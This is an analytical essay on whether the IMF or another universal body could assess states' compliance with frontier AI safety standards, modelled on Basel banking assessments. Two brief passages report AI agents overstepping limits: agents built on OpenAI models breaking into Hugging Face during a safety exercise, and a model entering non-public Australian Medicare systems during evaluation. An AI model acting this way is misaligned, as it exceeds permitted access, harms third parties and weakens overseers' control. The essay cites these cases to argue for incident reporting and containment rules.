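# Which universal institution could assess national compliance with frontier AI standards?

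## How an institution comes to check standards it did not write

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Companies in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, develop nearly all of it. If those countries' governments agree on safety standards, they may well do so as a club, a small group of states that writes standards without the rest of the world. Who could then assess whether both the club's members and other states follow the standards?

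The states that draft frontier AI standards are poor candidates to assess compliance with them. Each would be assessing itself and its rivals, and states that had no part in the drafting would have little reason to accept the results. The obvious alternative is a universal institution, an international body open to all states and with nearly all of them as members, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). But such a body would be checking standards it did not write, in a field where it may employ few experts. In finance, the IMF and the World Bank routinely assess countries against standards written mostly by other bodies.

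The practice grew out of the emerging-market crises of the 1990s. The Standards and Codes Initiative followed those crises, according to the IMF (2017), and now covers 12 policy areas, including banking supervision, auditing and insolvency law. According to the IMF's *Standards & Codes* (2025), the Fund developed the standards on data, fiscal transparency and monetary and financial policy transparency, and other standard setters, including the World Bank, developed the rest. In 1999 the two institutions added the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), which examines a country's whole financial system. A Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSC) summarizes how far a country follows a single standard. By the 2003 review, staff had produced 343 ROSCs for 89 economies, though the IMF noted that participation was uneven across regions.

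### One standard, from drafting to grades

Banking supervision is the clearest example of the procedure. The standard is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), which sets out 29 principles. The first 13 cover the supervisor's powers, independence, staff and methods, and the other 16 cover the rules it imposes on banks. Each principle has essential criteria, which are minimum requirements for every country. Some also have additional criteria, which describe best practice for countries with more complex banks.

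The Committee is a small body, but it revised the text with others. The IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* describes a task force of member countries, non-member countries and staff from the IMF and the World Bank. A three-month public consultation followed, and in April 2024 supervisors and central bankers from more than 90 jurisdictions endorsed the result. So the future assessors helped write the standard, and many of the countries they would assess had accepted it in advance. An AI club that skipped this step would give its conduit a standard that most of the assessed states had never agreed to.

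Next, the standard needs a board's approval. IMF staff asked their Executive Board to endorse the revised principles for all assessments begun after its decision. This required only a simple majority of the votes cast. World Bank staff sent the text to their own Board for information only. According to the IMF, both boards had endorsed the 12 policy areas as a whole years earlier. The 2024 draft decision is one paragraph long, and no member state had to ratify anything.

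The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* requires 47 countries with systemically important financial sectors to undergo a stability assessment, 32 of them every five years and the other 15 every ten. Assessment is voluntary for other countries. In developing and emerging economies, the World Bank takes part and covers financial development.

However, the IMF states in a footnote that assessment against international standards is voluntary for all countries, including the 47. A country can go through a mandatory FSAP and receive a narrower review without a full set of grades. The IMF's *Austria Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note on Selected Issues in Banking* (2026), for instance, covers only the supervision of Austria's less significant banks. This gap affects whether the countries that write the banking standard are assessed against it. Every Basel Committee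 member is on the mandatory list, and IMF staff expected members to request a graded assessment as part of their commitment to the standard, but the IMF has no means of enforcing this.

The visit is labour-intensive. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommends two outside assessors with strong supervisory backgrounds, who should see confidential files as well as published law. *Switzerland* (Seal and O'Doherty, 2025) describes one such mission in full. Katharine Seal of the IMF and Jane O'Doherty, an external expert, spent three weeks in the country in October and November 2024. The Swiss authorities supplied a self-assessment, answered questionnaires and opened supervisory documents in confidence. The assessors also met the finance department, the central bank, audit firms and banks. The resulting report runs to more than 280 pages. The mission depended on Swiss cooperation, and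 the Committee considers a fair assessment impossible without such cooperation.

Assessors grade each principle on a four-step scale or mark it "not applicable". Suppose an AI standard contained one requirement with three parts: a state has legal power to require testing of models above a threshold before release, it requires developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time, and it has a staffed authority that can check both. The last column below applies the Basel grades to this requirement, using invented cases.

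| Grade | Meaning in the Basel method | The sample requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The country meets all applicable essential criteria without significant deficiencies | Both legal duties exist, and records show the authority enforcing them |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings raise no doubt about the authority's ability and intent to comply fully in a set time | Everything is in place, but a few incident reports arrive late |
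| Materially non-compliant | Severe shortcomings persist despite formal rules, and supervision is clearly ineffective or the authority's ability to comply is in doubt | The law requires tests, but nobody at the authority can interpret the results |
| Non-compliant | The country has not substantively implemented the principle, misses several criteria, or supervises in a manifestly ineffective way | The state has no power to require tests and no office to receive reports |

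The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision deliberately set the two middle grades far apart to force assessors to make a clear statement. But it calls grading inexact and tells readers to give more weight to the commentary than to the grade. It also warns against comparing countries by counting grades, because a country with many systemically important banks has to meet a higher standard than one with a few small lenders.

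Countries still count their grades. Uzbekistan volunteered for its first FSAP, and the IMF's *Republic of Uzbekistan* (2025) contains the detailed assessment. The Central Bank of Uzbekistan reported that 4 of the 29 principles were graded compliant and 16 largely compliant. Tashkent Times (2025) reported the other nine as "significantly non-compliant", which is evidently its translation of the "materially non-compliant" grade. In a later report, the Central Bank of Uzbekistan combined the top two grades and called the system "positive" on 20 of 29 principles. The same report describes a reform roadmap for 2025–2028 that draws on the recommendations.

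Publication is the last step, and the country can veto it. At the end of the final mission, the assessors give the authorities a confidential memorandum. A stability report then goes to the IMF's Executive Board. The IMF presumes that the country will publish the report but cannot require it to. ROSCs are likewise published at the member's request. An older IMF summary, *Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes*, put the share of ROSCs published at about 74 percent.

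### Judging the state, and judging it against something

The IMF's assessors examine a country's financial regulator and do not audit its banks. In Switzerland, for example, they examined FINMA, the financial regulator, while private audit firms check the banks on FINMA's behalf.

They found a problem that no audit of a bank was designed to detect. FINMA had understood the weaknesses of Credit Suisse, the large bank that collapsed in 2023 and was taken over with state assistance, and had repeatedly acted on them. According to Seal and O'Doherty, it lacked the legal power to enforce its measures. When a bank appeals against one of FINMA's corrective measures, the appeal immediately suspends the measure, and one systemically important bank fought a capital charge through the courts from 2016 to 2024 before losing.

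An AI authority could face the same problem. A firm-level auditor would test a model or compare a developer's incident log with what happened, while someone assessing the state would read the statute, interview the authority's staff and look at past orders. Given the Swiss case, that assessor would also check whether an appeal suspends an order to test. If it does, the developer could release the model long before a court ruled, and the state's power to require testing before release would have little effect. Jurisdictional certification, a proposal to certify a state's AI regulation rather than firms or models, relies on the same distinction between assessing a state and assessing a firm.

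A compliance assessment also differs from a readiness assessment. In a compliance assessment, the assessor uses published criteria to judge whether a state meets stated requirements, while in a readiness assessment, the assessor describes how prepared a state is to use or govern AI, without passing or failing it. The Basel method includes a version of each. Assessors grade compliance with the principles, and they describe, without grading, what the Committee calls preconditions, such as sound economic policy, working courts, competent accountants and a plan for crises. A serious weakness in a precondition can still lower the grade of a principle that depends on it.

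For AI, a readiness report might record a national strategy, a data-protection law and a good supply of computer scientists. A state could have all three and still have no official with the power to hold back an untested model, so a readiness report cannot replace a finding on whether the state meets the sample requirement. An institution with a readiness programme has contacts in many ministries and some practice in collecting evidence, but has not yet had to tell a member government that it falls short.

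### Four questions for any candidate

An institution first needs a mandate for the assessment, either in its founding text or from a decision of its governing body. In banking, the mandate came from a decision of the IMF's Board, which rested on the Fund's existing duty to monitor its members' economies. That decision was easy because the Board was updating a standard in a field where the Fund had worked for decades. A first decision on AI would also have to show why the subject belongs to the institution.

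A universal institution should cover the United States, China and most other states. On paper, the IMF does. It has 191 members, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review*. China is on the five-year FSAP cycle, and the United States, as a Basel Committee member, is also on the mandatory list. But membership alone proves little, because a country may decline the graded part of the assessment. An institution that assesses compliance with AI standards needs the main AI powers as members and some reason for them to accept grading.

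The institution would also need staff with the technical competence to judge a model test. Banking assessors judge whether a supervisor can challenge a bank's risk models, without rerunning the models themselves, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision holds that only people with practical experience can make that judgement. Similarly, an AI assessor would not have to test models personally, but would have to recognise a weak test, such as one in which the testers made little effort to draw out what the model can do. Many of the public servants with this skill work in AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Relatively few states have such institutes, and the likely members of a club are among them. A conduit would therefore probably have to borrow assessors from the club whose members it was assessing, or train its own over several years.

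Leverage, meaning what a state stands to lose in money, market access or reputation from a bad result, is the hardest to pin down. A poor Basel grade carries no penalty of its own, so its effect depends on how readers respond. The IMF said one aim of the initiative was to help market participants "discriminate better among investment opportunities", and rating agencies have used the reports. Domestic politics can add to this leverage. In FINMA's *FSAP report 2025 by the International Monetary Fund*, the Swiss regulator welcomes recommendations for stronger powers, many of which were already in Swiss reform plans, so the outside assessment gave it another argument at home. It is hard to see who would play the investors' part for AI. Lenders have much less interest in whether a country's government can interpret a model evaluation than in whether its banks are sound, so someone would have to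 attach consequences to failure deliberately.

### What finance had and AI lacks

When the FSAP began, its assessors travelled to countries that already had a central bank or supervisory agency with inspectors, the power to grant licences, and files the assessors could examine. Many states have no authority responsible for frontier AI. An assessor applying the sample requirement there could record "non-compliant" without investigating anything, and the government would learn nothing new.

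The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allows a "not applicable" grade only where supervisors know about an activity and could act on it, and where the activity has no realistic chance of growing large enough to pose a risk. It applies this rule even to countries that argue their unsupervised banking activities are tiny. Applied to AI, the rule would deny the exemption to the states that most want it. Most of them host no frontier developer, but a government with nobody monitoring AI cannot show that it is aware of the activity or able to act. An institution checking compliance with AI standards would need either a softer rule or a lighter set of criteria for states that only use frontier models.

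The Basel Committee draws its criteria from established supervisory practice, even if some countries have yet to adopt it in full. For frontier AI the practice is young, and a test that is adequate for one generation of models may miss what the next can do. The Committee published its principles in 1997 and revised them in 2006, 2012 and 2024. Switzerland went about ten years between its last two gradings. The schedule may change, since the IMF promised a review of the FSAP by April 2027 in its *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2027 Work Program* (2026). But even at the present five-year interval, developers would release several generations of frontier models between one assessment of a country and the next.

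## The frontier AI standards a state could be checked against

The Basel principles address banking supervisors, whereas most texts on frontier AI tell developers what to do with their models. A club could not pass such a text to the IMF or a similar body unchanged, because it would give someone assessing a state very little to grade. These are the main texts as they stood in early December 2026:

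| Text | Who wrote it | Whom it addresses | What someone assessing a state could grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models (2024) | EU legislators | Developers, by law | Whether the European Commission has the powers it needs and uses them |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | Developers that choose to sign | Nothing directly, though its deadlines could serve as criteria |
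| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments | Developers, voluntarily | Nothing in its present form |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | The British and South Korean governments, with companies | Companies that signed | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | National standards bodies | Any organisation that adopts it | Whether national law requires certification |
| California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | State legislatures | Large developers, by law | Reporting deadlines and the offices that receive the reports |
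| White House accord (2026) | The Trump administration and six companies | The six companies, voluntarily | Very little, since the duties fall on the companies |

One treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, does address governments. It obliges its parties to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to require testing before first use "where appropriate". But it sets no threshold for the models it covers and no deadline for reporting incidents, so two assessors could give the same national law opposite grades. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, has also published on AI, but on its use in finance.

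### Company duties and the governments behind them

The EU has the fullest set of binding rules. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The Commission can fine a developer, and can restrict or recall a model. It has held these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so an assessor visiting now would find few records of how officials apply the law.

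An assessor would also have to decide which government to assess. In the EU, the Commission supervises these models, so a mission to France or Germany would be assessing a government without the relevant powers. The EU itself is not a member of the IMF or the United Nations. In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a usual deadline of 72 hours. Neither state runs an official test before release. Congress could override both laws. Until it does, an assessor would have to choose between grading the country on federal law, which contains no comparable duty, and giving it credit for California's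 law. The IMF has some experience with this problem from American insurance, which the states supervise.

At the federal level, the White House relies on the voluntary accord it reached in September 2026 with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies have since agreed to deadlines, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian news report relaying Reuters. By the end of 2026 they must hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards of internal control, and an independent board committee must have met to review compliance. Someone auditing the companies could check all of this. Someone assessing the state would ask whether any official can act on the auditor's findings, and a voluntary accord gives no official the legal power to do so.

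The older voluntary texts are even less useful for assessing states. The Hiroshima code lists eleven actions for developers, including testing before and after release, and companies report their progress through an OECD framework. At Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised that by February 2025 they would publish safety frameworks explaining which dangers they test for and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Those commitments are now mostly of historical interest, but the EU code and the California law retain the idea of a published framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites two attempts by outside groups to grade the companies, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings. These grades apply to firms, so a country could host the best-rated developer without having any law on frontier AI safety.

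ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible for it and how staff assess its risks. Independent auditors can certify a company against it. A government could make the certificate compulsory, and an assessor could easily verify that. But the certificate covers management processes, so a well-run company could hold one and still test a dangerous model poorly. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards and finds that they align in some respects and diverge in others. This suggests that ISO standards could supply some of the vocabulary and structure for a frontier standard but not replace it.

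### What Washington and Beijing have produced

If the United States and China formed the core of a club, their own agreements would matter more than any of the texts above, but so far they have agreed only to talk. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported their first AI dialogue in September. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two statements, which nearly match except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

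EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent included pre-release checks on advanced systems in the expected American agenda, which would have covered part of the sample requirement. The Chinese summary did not list that item.

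Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent then announced an understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them.

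There is therefore nothing yet to assess compliance against. Trump's position also creates a difficulty for any universal institution. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that, during the same trip, he told Asia-Pacific leaders the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He appears willing to agree rules with one rival but not to let a wider body impose them. An assessment the United States had agreed to in advance might not count as imposition, but his administration has given no sign of wanting one.

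The incident channel is the most promising part of the arrangement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Each government would therefore have a practical reason to find out whether the other's reporting system works. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic in the same report, and thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

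### Building a requirement for states

The sample requirement has three parts: legal power to require testing before release, a deadline for reporting serious incidents, and a staffed authority that can check both. It is based on duties that developers already have somewhere, and it lists what a government would need to enforce them. It is an illustration, and no government or standards body has adopted it.

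Whether the EU meets the requirement depends on how "power to require testing" is read. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models but does not license releases. It probably meets the requirement on paper if a legal duty to test is enough, but it may fall short if an official must be able to hold back a particular model until the results arrive.

A usable standard would also have to name the dangers that tests must cover. China makes providers of public generative AI services register and pass a security assessment. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes a Chinese draft standard that sets out the tests a model must pass before registration. The draft is part of domestic work that concentrates on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and content security. An assessor who read only the statutes might therefore grade China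 above the United States on testing, even if the Chinese tests mainly checked for forbidden content and did little to check, say, whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

An assessor could then work through six questions, which are also illustrative:

| Question | Evidence the assessor would need |
|---|---|
| Does the law define which models it covers, and can officials update the definition without new legislation? | The statute and regulations, and a list of the models that developers have notified |
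| Can the authority order a test for named dangers and delay release until it has the results, even if the developer appeals? | The statute, the rules on appeals, past orders and court decisions |
| Must developers report serious incidents within a fixed time, including those involving unreleased models? | The legal definition of an incident, and a dated register that the assessor can compare with publicly known cases |
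| Can the authority's staff recognise a weak test? | Staff lists and budgets, interviews, and written comments by staff on real test reports |
| Has the authority ever challenged a developer, and what happened next? | Confidential correspondence and enforcement files |
| Does the authority know who is training very large models on its territory, and can foreign authorities reach it in an emergency? | Data-centre records, agreements with other governments, and logs of alerts or exercises |

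Assessors could answer only the first question mostly from published documents. For the rest, they would need the kind of access to files that Switzerland gave the IMF's team. In AI, those files would contain trade secrets and possibly instructions for causing serious harm. The United States and China would have strong reasons to refuse that access to each other's nationals. The question about appeals comes from the Swiss case.

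The incident question mentions unreleased models because of events in 2026. VOA's report on the incident channel cites a Reuters account of nearly 700 agents, built with OpenAI models, that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A law that covered only products already on sale could miss such a case. The break-in also shows that testing before release carries its own risks, so a fuller standard would need a criterion for how developers contain models during testing.

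### Developers, hosts and users

Few states could use the whole requirement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated in 2025 that the United States held about three-quarters of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, and China about 15 percent. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and Epoch's catalogue covers only a fraction of the world's computing capacity, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to change the general picture. KJZZ reports that Trump has announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States, which may widen the gap further.

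**States with frontier developers** are the United States, China and perhaps a few others, depending on where the threshold is set. France, home of Mistral AI, might qualify under a low threshold but not a high one. All three parts of the requirement apply to these states, and their failures would matter most to everyone else.

Fixed thresholds would also change this group over time. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, California, Illinois's SB 315 and the draft federal Great American AI Act all use 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. The think tank sees no strong technical basis for these numbers. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, and the think tank cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that covers a few American and Chinese companies today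 could cover ordinary products from many countries within a few years.

**States that host large computing clusters**, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, may have no frontier developer of their own. A foreign company can rent their computers to train a model and then release it from somewhere else, so an authority with the power to test models before release would often have none to test. It would still need to know who is using the computers and to require data-centre operators to report serious incidents. The United States treats such rentals as a security matter. In November it tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times. A host state that kept records of its data centres' large customers would have information that neither the developer's government nor the club could easily collect.

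**Most states only use the models.** If a small country demanded its own test, the developer could withhold the product there. The EU can make such demands because few companies want to lose its market. For most user states, the relevant standards are incident reporting by local companies and a staffed office that can receive a warning and act on it.

Even those parts would not protect a user state alone. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. According to EconoTimes, the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. An Australian duty on companies that deploy AI would not have applied to a model still in development abroad, so Australia depended on the developer, or a government with authority over it, to report the incident. User states therefore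 have a direct interest in honest grades for the United States and China, and could reasonably ask for those before agreeing to be graded themselves.

### Why frontier practice resists standards

The sample requirement doesn't specify how to test a model, and there is good reason to leave that out. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in large language models as a case study. The interviewees generally respected the established bodies, chiefly ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), for their procedures and reputation. But an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Faster procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and they involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to shape the standard in their own interests.

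Companies also have less incentive to adopt standards for safer AI than standards that make their products work together, such as a common railway gauge. Safety standards mostly protect other people, so companies need pressure from law, customers or reputation to adopt them. Interviewees said that take-up of international AI standards was low, and that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies had largely not taken part in drafting them. Certificates for models also become outdated as developers change the models, and some interviewees preferred certifying the organisation instead. That preference supports assessing institutions, and assessing a national authority would extend the approach from companies to government.

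Wider participation also has drawbacks. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, and their joint AI committee, SC 42, had 45 participating and 25 observing members. But interviewees described large delegations from richer countries and frequent abstentions from poorer ones. Some said that big technology companies placed experts in several national committees at once. Efforts to bring in new participants had also slowed the work, because they reopened questions that others had nearly settled. A club might see this as a reason to draft standards alone.

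Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should standardise "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" technical detail to faster organisations such as industry consortia and AI safety institutes. They separate standards, which guide rules and processes, from specifications, which set detailed technical requirements. Questions about whether a regulator has legal powers, qualified staff and a working incident register are close to the trailing edge, since other industries settled similar ones long ago. The question of how hard a tester must push a model to reveal a dangerous ability is at the leading edge. A state-level standard could contain the institutional questions and refer to a separate testing specification that experts revise every few months.

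Their evidence applies only in part. Fairness is unusually contested. One interviewee noted that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Governments may find it easier to agree that a model should not help someone build a biological weapon. The findings on speed probably apply more strongly to dangerous capabilities, where the tests are newer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its definitions of risk terms from ISO but identifies unsolved problems throughout the risk-management process, so a shared vocabulary has not produced settled methods.

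### Three models of who should write them

If AI security institutes understand the tests best, they could help to write the standards. Fort compares three ways of doing this and rates each on responsiveness (how fast it can produce and revise a standard), legitimacy and expertise:

| Who writes | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the United States, the EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
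| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The full membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared terminology and technical interfaces |

The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and some rest on political conditions that have since changed. Fort expected the institutes to deepen their cooperation and described the Seoul signatories as fairly like-minded, which is harder to say now that the American president rejects global regulation. The proposal for the United States and China has held up better. It suggested that the two might build trust through work on incident response, and in 2026 they chose an incident channel as one of their first joint projects. Its weakness, like the channel's, is that other countries would have no part in the negotiations.

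According to the ratings, the groups with the expertise to write a demanding standard have the least standing to ask other countries to accept it. Fort treats the models as complementary and suggests that the smaller group could submit its drafts to SC 42 to make them international standards. This would serve roughly the same purpose as the consultation with non-members on the Basel principles. However, ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, and a government should not have to buy the criteria for its own assessment. Going through SC 42 would also add time. A requirement for legal powers and a staffed authority could still be useful after two or three years, but a testing method might be obsolete before SC 42 approved it.

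## The IMF: economic surveillance

The IMF has nearly universal membership, and its staff visit most members every year. But its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, limits it to money, exchange rates and economic stability, so it could assess a country's rules on frontier AI only so far as they bear on those subjects.

### What a consultation involves

The IMF monitors its members' economies, a task it calls surveillance. It does most of this through Article IV consultations, named after the treaty article that obliges members to take part. Unlike an FSAP, a consultation covers the whole economy, and it should take place annually. The Fund completed 138 consultations and related exercises in the year to April 2026, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026).

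A team of IMF economists studies the country's data and then travels to the capital, usually for a week or two. It meets the finance ministry and the central bank, and often legislators, businesses and trade unions. Before leaving, it gives the authorities its preliminary findings. The team then writes a report for the IMF's Executive Board, which should reach its conclusions within 65 days of the end of the discussions, or within three months for poorer countries eligible for the Fund's cheapest loans. The government receives a summary of the directors' views, and the IMF publishes the staff report if the government agrees.

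The press release on Algeria's consultation, which the IMF (2026) concluded in September, illustrates the usual subjects. It concentrates on large budget deficits and shrinking financial reserves, but it also lists state-owned banks and controls on money laundering. So the IMF's economists also examine regulation when the economy depends on it.

They do not grade it, however. A consultation produces advice, and the staff have no checklist of criteria. If they reviewed AI testing this way, they would write a few paragraphs of recommendations that would be hard to compare with those for another country. A ROSC would suit the sample requirement much better.

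A ROSC also has a looser legal basis. It is a technical service that the IMF provides to countries that volunteer, and the Articles require only that such services be consistent with the IMF's purposes. A voluntary AI assessment would therefore be easier to justify than one under compulsory surveillance. It would still need some connection with economic stability, because the IMF's purposes concern economic stability.

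### The stability test

The IMF's *Decision on Bilateral and Multilateral Surveillance* (2012), usually called the Integrated Surveillance Decision, sets out the rules for compulsory surveillance. IMF staff may always examine a country's exchange-rate, monetary, fiscal and financial-sector policies. They may examine any other policy only to the extent that it significantly influences the country's present or prospective balance-of-payments stability or domestic stability.

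The balance of payments records a country's transactions with the rest of the world. The Decision treats it as stable when it does not cause disruptive exchange-rate movements and is not likely to. A government promotes domestic stability when it aims for orderly growth with reasonable price stability and for orderly economic and financial conditions. Neither definition mentions public safety as such.

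The test might apply to the sample requirement as follows, with the requirement's duties grouped by the kind of risk they address. The answers are an interpretation of the 2012 text, and the IMF has not ruled on any of them.

| What an assessor would examine | Link with economic stability | Open to examination? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether bank supervisors prepare for cyberattacks that use AI | An attack could halt payments and start a run on a bank | Yes, as financial-sector policy |
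| Whether banks must report serious AI incidents | Supervisors need the reports to contain a disruption | Yes, as financial-sector policy |
| Whether the state can require tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | A model released without such tests could expose many banks at once | Arguable where a frontier developer is based, weak elsewhere |
| Whether the state can require tests of help with biological weapons | A pandemic would damage any economy, but nobody can estimate well how much the tests reduce the risk | Doubtful |
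| Whether developers must report serious incidents outside finance | Most incidents would have no effect on the wider economy | Usually not |
| Whether a staffed authority can check all this | The link depends on which of the risks above it handles | Only for the work that passes |

Cyber risk is the easiest AI risk to fit within IMF surveillance because the IMF already treats it as a threat to financial stability. In a May 2026 report, its staff warned that extreme losses from a cyberattack could leave banks short of funds and raise doubts about their solvency (Dawn, *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*, 2026). Banks share software and suppliers, so an AI model that found one serious flaw could help an attacker reach many of them. An assessor could reasonably ask what a bank supervisor has done about this. It would be harder to justify asking what the same government requires of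 the company that built the model, because the company's connection to bank losses is less direct.

The Executive Board could decide that all frontier safety policy falls within surveillance because a real AI catastrophe would wreck any economy. The words "significantly" and "prospective" leave room for this reading. But the IMF has not treated severity alone as enough to make a subject its business. A reactor accident can also ruin an economy, and the Fund still leaves reactor safety to other bodies.

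The test also applies country by country, which makes it a poor basis for a common standard. The United States has a large and heavily funded AI industry, so IMF staff could argue that American AI policy affects American stability. They could hardly argue the same for a small country that only uses imported models. The IMF could defend this difference, because it promises similar treatment only to members in similar circumstances. But it could then discuss AI policy with only a few governments and would have no programme for assessing the rest.

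Even in the American case, the staff would be examining the economic effects of AI rules, which can count against strict rules. Suppose a testing law delayed releases and led investors to cut spending on data centres. An economist concerned with growth might recommend a lighter law, while someone checking the sample requirement would count that change as a step backwards.

### What the Fund may ask of a member

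The IMF may discuss a policy that passes the test, but the country does not have to change it. The Decision recommends that members avoid economic and financial policies that cause domestic instability, and a country that ignores this recommendation is not presumed to be in breach of the treaty. The IMF must also give members the benefit of any reasonable doubt. These rules are sensible for economic advice, where experts often disagree, but they would make it very hard to record that a country had failed to meet an AI standard.

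The harm from a weak testing law may fall mostly on other countries, for example if a flawed American model helps someone attack a bank in Kenya. The IMF calls such effects spillovers. According to an IMF note on the 2012 rules, consultations should cover spillovers from any economic policy when they significantly affect the working of the international monetary system, meaning the arrangements for exchange rates, payments, capital flows and reserves. IMF staff may suggest alternatives that would be better for the world, but they cannot require a country to adopt them.

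The Decision has a rarely used procedure that could fit better. When a problem threatens the monetary system and requires several members to act together, the managing director can propose a multilateral consultation, and the Board can then require the members concerned to consult. The Fund held the first in 2006 and 2007, on trade imbalances, with the United States, China, Japan, the euro area and Saudi Arabia. A wave of AI-assisted attacks on payment systems might justify another. The existing talks between Washington and Beijing would not prevent this, because the rule gives precedence only to forums in which the Fund takes part. But the outcome would be a negotiation about policy, and neither government would have to accept a rating of its compliance.

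Access to documents is a harder limit. Article VIII of the treaty lists economic data that members must supply, such as trade figures and price indices, but it does not require them to give details that would disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. A test report on a named company's model is such a detail. An AI assessor would therefore depend on the kind of cooperation the Swiss authorities offered.

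European countries are less of a problem than they might seem. The Decision holds members of a currency union accountable for what its central institutions do on their behalf, so the Fund holds discussions with euro-area institutions as well as with each government. The Fund could not simply extend this practice to the European Commission's supervision of AI models, which covers the whole EU and has nothing to do with the currency. But the precedent shows that its staff can work with a body that is not an IMF member.

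A 2012 IMF announcement made clear that only an amendment to the Articles could change members' obligations to the Fund. The Executive Board can reinterpret the stability test, but it cannot use it to create a duty to regulate AI.

### From climate to AI

The Board has stretched the test before. According to the advocacy group Bretton Woods Project (2025), its 2021 review of surveillance added climate change, gender and inequality as "macrocritical" subjects, the Fund's term for those that matter to a whole economy, although the Articles mention none of them. The staff argued that a drought can damage exports and public finances, or that low employment among women can hold back growth, and then gave advice on policies that affect these subjects.

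Frontier AI could enter surveillance in the same way, and to some extent it has. *New Surveillance Tests* (Pazarbasioglu, 2024) lists it first among the changes to which surveillance must adapt, before climate change and ageing populations. According to the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Fund is bringing AI into its surveillance and technical assistance, with attention to growth, jobs and financial stability. In April 2026 its staff published a scenario exercise, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026). All of this work concerns AI's possible effects on economies, so it gives the Fund a reason to employ people who understand the technology, but little practice in judging whether a government can test it.

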